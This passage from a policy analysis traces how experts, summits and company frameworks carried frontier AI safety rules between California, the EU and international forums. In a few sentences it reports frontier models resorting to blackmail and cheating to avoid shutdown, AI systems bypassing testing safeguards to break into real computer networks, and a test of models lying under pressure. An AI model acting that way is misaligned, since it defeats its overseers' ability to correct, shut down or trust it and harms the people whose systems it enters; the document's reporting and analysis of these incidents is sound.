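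| Person or group | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Supported it | Reviewed the expert report and supported the bill | Chaired the Code's group on technical risk mitigation |
| Rishi Bommasani | – | Lead writer of the expert report | Vice-chair for transparency |
| Anka Reuel | – | Helped write the expert report | Vice-chair for companies' internal risk management |
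| Markus Anderljung | – | Reviewed the expert report | Vice-chair for companies' internal risk management |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Supported it | Supported it | – |
| Stuart Russell | Supported it | – | Joined a 2026 letter urging full enforcement |
| Fei-Fei Li | Opposed it | Co-led the expert report | – |
| Encode | Co-sponsored it | Co-sponsored it | – |
| Secure AI Project | – | Co-sponsored it | – |
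| The Future Society | – | – | Co-wrote the 2026 letter |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | – | – | European branch co-chairs the Act's Advisory Forum |
| R Street Institute | Urged a veto | – | – |

A dash in the table doesn't prove that someone wasn't involved, since private advice leaves no public record. The table omits New York and Illinois, but experts may have influenced those states' laws indirectly, because both laws took much of their text from SB 53.

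### Yoshua Bengio in Sacramento and Brussels

Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. On 7 August 2024 Bengio, Hinton, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses in support of SB 1047. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it would not have required a licence and would have let companies assess their own risks. They also rejected the claim that start-ups would leave the state, noting that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million and applied to any developer doing business in California,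 wherever it was based.

They added that SB 1047 was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China. This is a clear example of an argument carrying over, and it came only six days after the AI Act entered into force. The comparison was only partly right. The Act covers smaller models and more kinds of risk, but it has no equivalent of the bill's shutdown requirement or annual audit.

A week later Bengio defended the bill in a Fortune article, *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He was answering Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047 in the same magazine. Bengio argued that the bill's requirements closely matched promises that companies had already made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. This time he did not mention Europe. According to a note at the end, Senator Wiener's office facilitated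 the article. Wiener had introduced the bill six months before, so at least on this occasion the legislator enlisted the expert to defend a decision he had already made. Simmons and colleagues warned of the same pattern with Latin American governments and their Chicago-trained economists.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, and the next day the Commission announced that Bengio would chair one of the Code's four working groups. Despite the timing, this does not appear to be venue shopping in response to the veto. Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, reports that applications closed on 25 August, so Bengio must have sought the European role while the bill was still before the legislature.

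The job in Brussels also differed from advocacy. The European Commission made the chairs responsible for synthesising submissions, and the first consultation alone brought in almost 430. Condensing so many submissions into one text gave the chairs considerable influence over it, but the AI Act had already fixed the duties that the Code was to explain. All the chairs and vice-chairs signed the draft that Oliver, Peukert and colleagues circulated for comment in November 2024, so it is impossible to attribute a particular clause to Bengio.

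Bengio returned to California's debate in July 2025, when Encode AI (2025), a campaign group that co-sponsored SB 53, published statements from him and Hinton supporting the bill. This was the day before the Commission received the final Code. Bengio based his argument on recent laboratory evidence that frontier models can resort to blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down. Neither scientist mentioned the Code, although Bengio was as well placed as anyone to tell Californians what Europe had just decided about safety frameworks.

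### Rishi Bommasani and California's expert report

Bommasani, an American researcher at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, held two roles that were closer in subject. In Brussels he was vice-chair for transparency in the group on transparency and copyright, and in California he was one of two lead writers of a report whose advice centred on transparency. The jobs also ran at the same time. Newsom commissioned the report in the same month that the Commission announced its experts, and the documents from Brussels and California came out within four weeks of each other.

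This gave European ideas a route into California. Bommasani and colleagues advised the state to consider rules elsewhere and harmonise with them where appropriate, so that companies would not have to duplicate work. They also took several examples from the AI Act, such as whistleblowers' right to complain to a regulator. The flexible compute threshold that the Assembly committee traced to the Act also came through their report.

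However, the Act was a public law that any competent policy researcher would have consulted, even without a role in Brussels. The California report would be better evidence of a personal connection if it contained something that only a participant in the drafting could have known, such as an idea from an unpublished version of the Code, but no such example has come to light.

The overlap may also reflect Stanford's prominence in AI policy more than any shared policy programme. Three of the Code's 13 experts worked there: Bommasani, Reuel and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Li co-directs the institute that employs Bommasani and Schaake. A commission looking for well-known academics in AI policy will often choose people from the same few universities.

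In 2022, Anderljung and Charlotte Siegmann forecast that any European influence on federal AI law would come through the states. He later became one of the few people with a role in both the European Code and California's report, although reviewing a draft is a minor role.

### Scientists who argued against the bills

Li's role changed the most between the two Californian bills. She opposed Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, calling for a "moonshot mentality" towards AI, and said she would prefer federal rules. Newsom vetoed the bill and chose her as one of three leaders of the expert group. When Wiener introduced the transparency duties in his second bill, SB 53, his office cited the group's work as background and described Li as the "godmother of AI", although the group's report did not argue for or against any particular legislation.

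Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the research team Google Brain, also opposed SB 1047. LeCun had earlier signed a June 2023 open letter from European executives, which warned that the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, of whom LeCun is one, were therefore divided over California's bill.

Opponents without scientific credentials also linked the two debates. The day before the Assembly passed the bill, a coalition warned in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would set AI back "in California and beyond". Nine months later Adam Thierer of R Street, which had no seat in a European working group, also warned Congress about European rules.

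Companies' official positions did not represent all their experts either. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on a statement that called it feasible for frontier companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm. The signatories included the head of legal at xAI and Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

### Campaign groups and their money

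In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which often means helping to write it and organising its supporters. Encode co-sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. It also coordinated five open letters, together representing more than 150 organisations, against the federal moratorium on state AI laws. When Encode announced the new SB 53, it credited California's expert group and the companies' voluntary commitments, and did not mention the EU.

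The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, works more visibly in both places. It publishes a fortnightly newsletter on the AI Act, written by Risto Uuk, which lets a campaigner in Sacramento follow the debate in Brussels without employing anyone there. The newsletter also brings American news to Europeans. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) told European readers that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement after President Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress.

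The same issue summarises an open letter to EU leaders from the think tank The Future Society and two other groups, CeSIA and Pour Demain. Russell and two members of the European Parliament also signed it. The signatories wanted the Commission to enforce the rules on frontier models in full, if necessary by imposing fines or removing a model from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. They based their case on recent incidents in which AI systems had attacked European computer networks. Russell had argued for frontier rules on both sides of the Atlantic, but for different reasons. In 2024 he and his co-signatories told Californians that their bill was milder than Europe's law, an argument that would have made little sense in Europe.

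The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group based in Washington, has a European branch. The branch's deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, became co-chair of the AI Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026 and represents the forum's non-commercial members for two years. The group is better known for work on privacy and free expression than on catastrophic risk, so the groups active in both places are not all focused on extreme risks.

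Some of these experts and organisations have had the same funders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, granted about $5.6 million in 2016 for Russell's research centre at Berkeley and $2.4 million in 2017 for safety research at Bengio's institute in Montreal. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was another large donor. His FTX Future Fund gave to many AI safety projects in 2022 and dissolved when his company went bankrupt that year.

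All of this money predates SB 1047, so it can't have been payment for supporting that bill. It may have had a slower effect, by helping a field grow until its members were the obvious people to consult. Donors can also choose to fund researchers who already agree with them, as technology companies can with think tanks.

### Is one network over-represented?

Ahmed and colleagues give the fullest version of this criticism in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe an "AI safety epistemic community" that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the study of threats to human survival. They examined four places where the community recruits members and produces knowledge: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. These reinforce one another. A student might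 join a reading group, get career advice from the same movement, take a job at an AI company and read research on the community's forums, meeting similar assumptions at every stage. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community is assured of continuing influence in global debates because its members spread out across companies, universities and policy organisations.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on this study and says the culture the study describes drives much current research and policymaking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result.

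Supporters of the bills can reply that their coalition was much wider. A statement by SB 1047's sponsors, quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, listed more than 70 academics, over 120 employees of frontier companies, several large unions, 180 artists and the National Organization for Women. But a small core can organise a long list of supporters who never see a draft. In California's expert group, though, people from other traditions did the writing. The group included Deborah Raji, known for research on biased facial recognition, and one reviewer was Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of claims about existential risk.

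In Brussels, the Commission said it had selected the chairs for expertise and independence, with attention to geographical diversity and gender balance. They included specialists in copyright and human rights. Kroet reports that three members of the European Parliament from different parties had asked how the Commission was choosing the chairs and had received no answer by the day it announced them. Corporate Europe Observatory later complained that the model companies had too much access to the process.

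The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover only catastrophic risks, which are what this network worries about most. The EU's Code also covers manipulation and fundamental rights, which other campaigners have pressed for. This difference fits a network with more influence in the American states than in Europe, but it could also have other causes. A sponsor who had just lost one bill to a veto had good reason to keep the next one narrow, and the companies' voluntary commitments already focused on severe risks.

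### What studies of expert influence have found

Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community sustains itself, not whether it changes laws. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025), a larger quantitative study, deals more directly with policy. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues analysed 230,737 scientific papers that intergovernmental organisations, such as the UN and the World Bank, had cited between 2015 and 2023. They counted how many scientists it took to account for 30% of the cited papers in each field, dividing the credit for each paper equally among its authors.

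In climate modelling it took 258 people, or 0.62% of the cited scientists, and most of the leading authors belonged to one tight network of collaborators. In data science and AI it took 3.5% of the cited scientists, and the leading authors had no clear collaborative core. The organisations that cited AI research also had no dominant hub like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in climate policy.

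The climate results also suggest that a scientist's standing affects whether policy documents cite their work, regardless of topic. The researchers matched papers by influential climate scientists with papers on nearly the same subject by others. Policy documents cited 50% of the influential scientists' papers and 28% of the others. More than a third of the influential scientists had been IPCC authors, so personal contact with officials may explain some of the gap. Their papers may also have been better, since the researchers did not match papers on quality.

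This is compatible with a few people turning up in every debate on frontier AI, because frontier safety is a small part of AI research and can have a hub even if the whole field has none. The data also stop in 2023, before the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, gave the subject something like its own IPCC. And, as the paper notes, citations miss informal conversations and the politics of choosing advisers, which are probably the main ways somebody like Bengio would affect a law.

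### From overlap to influence

If experts carried ideas between jurisdictions, legislators should sometimes cite an expert's work from elsewhere as a reason for their decisions. There is one good example, from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee began its July analysis of SB 53 with critics who thought the evidence was too weak to justify regulation. It answered them with a warning from the International AI Safety Report that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, and it introduced Bengio by name as one of the "godfathers of AI".

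Wiener's statement in the same document shows how an expert finding can change when a legislator cites it. The international report had separated harms with established evidence, such as scams, from others. Bommasani and colleagues summarised the evidence for the second group, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, as "unclear but growing". Wiener quoted their list of harms as an example of "growing evidence" and left out "unclear", which made the evidence sound more certain.

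Even this example shows more influence on how SB 53 was justified than on whether there was a bill at all. Wiener had been trying to regulate frontier models since February 2024, almost a year before the full international report appeared. The committee was also relying on an international assessment, not on Bengio's work for the Code.

Legislative outcomes also suggest that individual experts don't have a strong influence. Bengio and Hinton supported both SB 1047, which failed, and SB 53, which passed. With Russell, they also endorsed a third Californian bill, SB 813. *Open letter*, by Hinton, Bengio and colleagues, called it the best-designed model yet. Bengio and Hinton's support can't explain why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. SB 53's softer duties and the governor's changed position are better explanations, although his expert group may have made it easier for him to sign.

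Outside assessment of risks is a similar case. Bommasani and colleagues called it essential, and four of the people who wrote or reviewed their report also had senior roles in drafting the Code. Although much the same advice was available in both places, the Code requires outside assessment, with exceptions, while SB 53 has only a disclosure rule.

Political science offers a plausible reason for the difference. Drawing on earlier work, Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, listed five conditions under which expert communities tend to persuade: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts have access to decision-makers; there are respected data and compatible institutional norms; the experts are more united than their opponents; and they intervene at an early or technical stage.

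Bengio was drafting technical guidance in Brussels under a law that politicians had already passed. In Sacramento, he was writing public letters weeks before the final vote on a bill that the governor could veto, and a rival group of famous scientists opposed him. Belfield predicted in 2020 that experts would lose some of their influence as AI became more political and the terms of debate hardened. That may have happened sooner in California, where the AI companies are a local industry, than in the working groups that wrote the Code.

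## International summits, reports and agreements

European and American officials also meet AI companies and scientists at international summits, where they agree on non-binding texts. A summit could still affect legislation if legislators later copy the agreed wording, if scientists and officials start working together, or if a joint statement puts pressure on a government that has not acted. State legislators wrote all the frontier AI statutes in the United States, but only the federal government represents the country at summits, and it has mostly opposed such laws since January 2025.

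### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and the EU signed its declaration, which recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. The governments also commissioned a scientific report on the risks, and Britain and the United States announced public institutes to test models. In May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to link such institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November.

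According to CSIS, the emphasis then moved from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, a year later, the AI Impact Summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

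This turn did not discourage US states from passing frontier laws, which suggests that summits have little influence on legislators. Newsom signed SB 53 seven months after the Paris summit, and Illinois passed the only state law with a compulsory audit three months after the Delhi summit. The earlier summits may still have had a delayed effect.

The G7 group of rich democracies, whose meetings the EU also attends, ran a parallel effort called the Hiroshima process. On 30 October 2023, the day of President Biden's executive order, it published a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and sharing information about incidents. The United States and the EU accepted this list of good practices before the AI Act was final and before SB 1047 existed. But the list is so general that almost any frontier law would resemble it. In February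 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a standard questionnaire for companies to report how they follow the code.

The AI Act gives such work a formal route into European rules. Article 56 requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages codes of practice, and the first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code gave standards from AI safety institutes as an example. The AI Office represents the EU in the institute network, so the unit that enforces the Act also compares testing methods with foreign governments. California's SB 53 provides a less direct route, because it requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks but lets them choose the standards.

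### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024, are the clearest example of an international text that addresses the same subjects as later laws. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Eleven of the twenty are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

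Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. A company that could not do this would not develop or deploy the model. Each company would also explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing its models. The companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise them for breaking a promise. CSIS counts the commitments among the lightest of the nine documents it compared, and thinks they probably reflect negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

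Only twelve companies had published a framework when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, so at least eight signatories had missed the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't explain those. It probably explains some of the others, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks or drafts in February 2025, as the deadline arrived.

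Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

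Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which was the central commitment made at Seoul. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Most companies kept wide discretion over decisions such as pausing development. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards. Some commitments also became weaker in later versions without a clear justification.

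The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. The researchers also scored what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published, and most of these frameworks were of little use for that purpose.

### From the Seoul promises to the laws

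The table compares the main promises with the two sets of rules that followed in 2025.

| Promise in Seoul | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Required, though a summary can be enough | Required, with redactions |
| Set thresholds for severe risks | Required, as tiers of risk | Required |
| Hold back a model whose risks cannot be reduced enough | Required | Not required |
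| Explain whether outsiders help to assess risks | Outside evaluation required, with exceptions | Disclosure required |

The EU's Code of Practice includes the promise AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 to hold back a dangerous model, whereas California's SB 53 requires developers only to describe how they weigh their safeguards when deciding to deploy one. On outside assessment, SB 53 is closer to the Seoul commitments because its disclosure rule requires little more than the companies had already offered, while the Code goes further. Neither text looks like a copy of the commitments. Both also require developers to report incidents to a government, a duty that is not in the Seoul text and must have come from somewhere else.

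Legislators have seldom relied on the Seoul commitments by name. SB 53's findings credit developers' voluntary practice but do not mention Seoul. Senator Wiener's office said the bill codified promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It could have meant the Seoul commitments, which all four had signed, or the promises they made to the White House in July 2023. The clearest citation in a debate over a bill came in August 2024, when Yoshua Bengio used the Seoul commitments to defend SB 1047. In that case an argument from an international summit carried over into a state legislative debate, though Newsom vetoed the bill.

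The Seoul summit influenced the wording of laws at most indirectly. It turned a practice of three leading companies into a promise by twenty companies in six countries. Legislators in Sacramento and the experts drafting the Code in Brussels could then describe a compulsory framework as normal. They might have done so without Seoul, because the companies they most wanted to regulate had already written frameworks.

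### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report, which became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 independent experts contribute. Around 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The report summarises evidence on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can more easily support it.

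The strongest evidence that legislators used the report is the Assembly privacy committee's answer to critics of SB 53. The report describes a dilemma in which governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary, while those that wait may leave society unprepared. The committee based its rebuttal on the risk of waiting. Although the report makes no recommendations, it gave the committee an argument for the bill, and opponents could have cited the risk of acting too early.

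The evidence of influence on the EU's Code is mostly circumstantial. Bengio chaired one of the Code's drafting groups while he was finishing the first full report, which came out between the Code's second and third drafts. All four risks that the Code singles out (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation) also appear in the report. But the report covers many other risks, including job losses and market concentration, and weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks were already standard in the companies' frameworks. The two texts alone therefore don't show whether one influenced the other.

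Bengio is also the best example of how a forum can bring people together. Britain named him chair of the report in November 2023, before he campaigned for SB 1047 or worked on the Code. He addressed a UN council meeting in September 2026, as The Canadian Press reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). His organisation LawZero later endorsed the Paris Call, a declaration France organised that November. So did SaferAI, through Henry Papadatos, who had co-written its study of company frameworks. The same people clearly keep appearing, but the forums may not be the reason, since Bengio was already one of the field's best-known scientists before Bletchley.

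### Calls for an international body in 2026

Safety returned to the diplomatic agenda in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards and got into real computer systems. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal with leaders from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one more country had joined by the next day.

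The leaders cited the recent break-ins as a reason to act, but every legislature could read about those too. If new laws follow, they could just as plausibly be a response to the break-ins as to the leaders' appeal.

President Trump rejected the idea at once. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI, The Canadian Press reported. His administration objected to sharing control over frontier models with other countries, not to all government control. In June it had used export controls to keep foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, as CSIS notes.

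On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, which was on the first list.

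Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Google and Meta had both signed in Seoul. The European Commission is also missing from the published lists, even though its president had signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have made a similar shutdown mechanism compulsory. The incidents of 2026 seem more likely to have prompted its voluntary promise than the example of SB 1047, which had failed two years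 earlier.

Governments promised to give whistleblowers secure channels, and recognised that their laws should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage. All the signatories agreed to publish evaluation results in a common format, but they set no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was weak, and the signatories did leave the hardest decisions to each company or country. The published wording also varies. The version on the Canadian site lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification".

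Canada has proposed a permanent body, the Technology Stability Board. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board has no legal powers, but national regulators have written many of its standards into binding rules, so it is a useful precedent for preparing legislation through a forum. The Financial Stability Board also had American support from the start, which the Canadian proposal lacks.

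Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" in November, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, had raised the idea of a safety organisation with his foreign counterparts by September, according to The Canadian Press's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). On 3 December, Solomon was still saying that something had to be set up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026). An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to support the board, according to Uuk.

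The UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, and a Finnish minister said the summit had heeded the September appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. On the same day, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

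There is little evidence so far that any of this has put effective pressure on a government. Five of the six governments on the first Paris list had already signed the September appeal, so Macron was mostly collecting signatures from governments that already agreed. Britain and Japan are more notable because neither was among the first signatories in September, but signing a declaration is easy for a government. The EU already has binding rules and is seeking international ones through several forums. Washington, whose support would matter most, has refused. Most state legislatures will not meet again until January, so a fair test of the 2026 initiatives must wait until the 2027 sessions.

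### Do pledges replace laws or prepare them?

One objection to international pledges is that they make binding rules less likely, because a government can sign one and do nothing more. The US response to Anthropic's Mythos model shows how a voluntary arrangement can take the place of a rule. After Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026, the White House considered an executive order requiring powerful models to be proven safe before release. According to CSIS, the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access. OpenAI also tried to substitute a pledge for a rule in 2025, when it asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to accept a signature on Europe's voluntary code as compliance with the state's rules.

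Defenders of voluntary pledges can point to California's SB 53. Companies wrote safety frameworks and promised at the Seoul summit to publish them, and since January 2026 the law has required them to do so. By the time legislators voted on the bill, a company that had signed the pledge could hardly argue that publishing a framework was impossible or ruinously expensive. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that match industry practice have become law and more demanding ones have mostly failed.

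Both sides may be describing the same process, in which a pledge makes a mild law easier to pass and a stricter one harder to justify. The mild law then has the same weaknesses as the pledge. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company takes on more legal risk by promising to pause at a measurable threshold than by promising to "consider" a pause, which leaves it almost nothing to violate. Illinois's auditors, who start work in 2028, will face the same difficulty if the plans they check are still as vague as those of 2025.

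## How companies apply one jurisdiction's rules elsewhere

Frontier developers mostly sell the same models in Europe and the United States, so a safety test that a company runs for the EU's AI Office also covers the model that Californians use. This is compliance spillover only if the company would not have run the test without European law. Many company practices don't show whether European law made the difference, because the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the companies' own earlier policies all call for them. Duties that only one law imposes are better evidence of spillover. For example, the Code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, which the three state laws do not cover.

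### OpenAI's one document for two laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves both as the safety framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework that signatories of the Code must give the AI Office.

OpenAI also merged the definitions. Its document uses the EU's term, "systemic risk", for the risks under both laws and includes California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. It covers any model that falls under either law. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would go through OpenAI's process even though SB 53 does not apply to it.

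| Part of the document | Where OpenAI applies it |
|---|---|
| Risk tiers, safeguards and the decision to deploy | Everywhere |
| Protection of model weights | Everywhere |
| Publishing material changes within 30 days | Everywhere |
| Incident reports | To each authority, by its own deadline |
| Updating a model's report when the case for accepting its risks weakens | Models subject to the AI Act |
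| Oversight by the board of OpenAI Ireland | EU only |
| A remediation plan after a failure to follow the Code | EU only |

The European parts mostly concern corporate oversight and dealings with the regulator, which a company can cheaply confine to one market. The parts that concern the model itself apply everywhere. The theory of the Brussels effect predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that European law changed the parts about the model. For instance, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The Code requires this and SB 53 does not, but OpenAI had already made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024.

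The 30-day rule is a small example of influence in the other direction, from California to Europe. It matches SB 53's deadline for publishing changes to a framework, and European readers also benefit because OpenAI has only one public document for both laws.

European law seems to have affected what OpenAI's document says about manipulation more than how OpenAI tests for it. OpenAI lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks, but estimates severity and probability only for the other three: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring a model after release often works better than testing it beforehand.

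OpenAI also keeps its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties. By OpenAI's account, much of the practice predates the laws, which determined how the company had to describe it.

### How the other developers responded

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 first signatories, and the largest developers among them are still on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on the list.

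Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) is weak evidence of a company's conduct. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that signatories gain legal certainty that others lack, but the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the Act, as METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, points out.

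| Company | Signed the Code? | Main public document | Relation to its voluntary policy | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Separate | Listed, without risk tiers |
| Anthropic | Yes | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Separate | Not in its announced list of risks |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | The same document | Covered |
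| xAI | Safety chapter only | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | The same document | Covered |
| Meta | No | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | The same document | Not among its three risk areas |

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its compliance framework for that law "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains voluntary and can go beyond the law or differ from it. A company might prefer to keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document because California can fine it for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53.

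Google has one policy for all jurisdictions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, tentatively welcomes this and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did not need separate compliance documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds for risks including manipulation. Google is therefore more likely than OpenAI to have applied a European requirement worldwide, although it may have wanted to study manipulation anyway.

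xAI offers the clearest comparison, because it published two versions of its framework six months apart. In the first, dated two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) said that it complied with the California law and quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk in full. It covered malicious use and loss of control, and set two numerical limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

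The second version took effect about a month before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. In it, xAI (2026) cited the Code and adopted its four risk areas, but did not mention SB 53 and dropped both numerical limits. xAI now promised to develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks were acceptable. This closely follows the Code's Measure 4.2, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises as a rule for go/no-go decisions. The new promise covers more than the old limits did, but is harder for an outsider to check.

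xAI did not restrict the new version to Europe, so it is the best documentary evidence of a developer applying European rules everywhere. The larger European fines may help explain the change. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million under the AI Act, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

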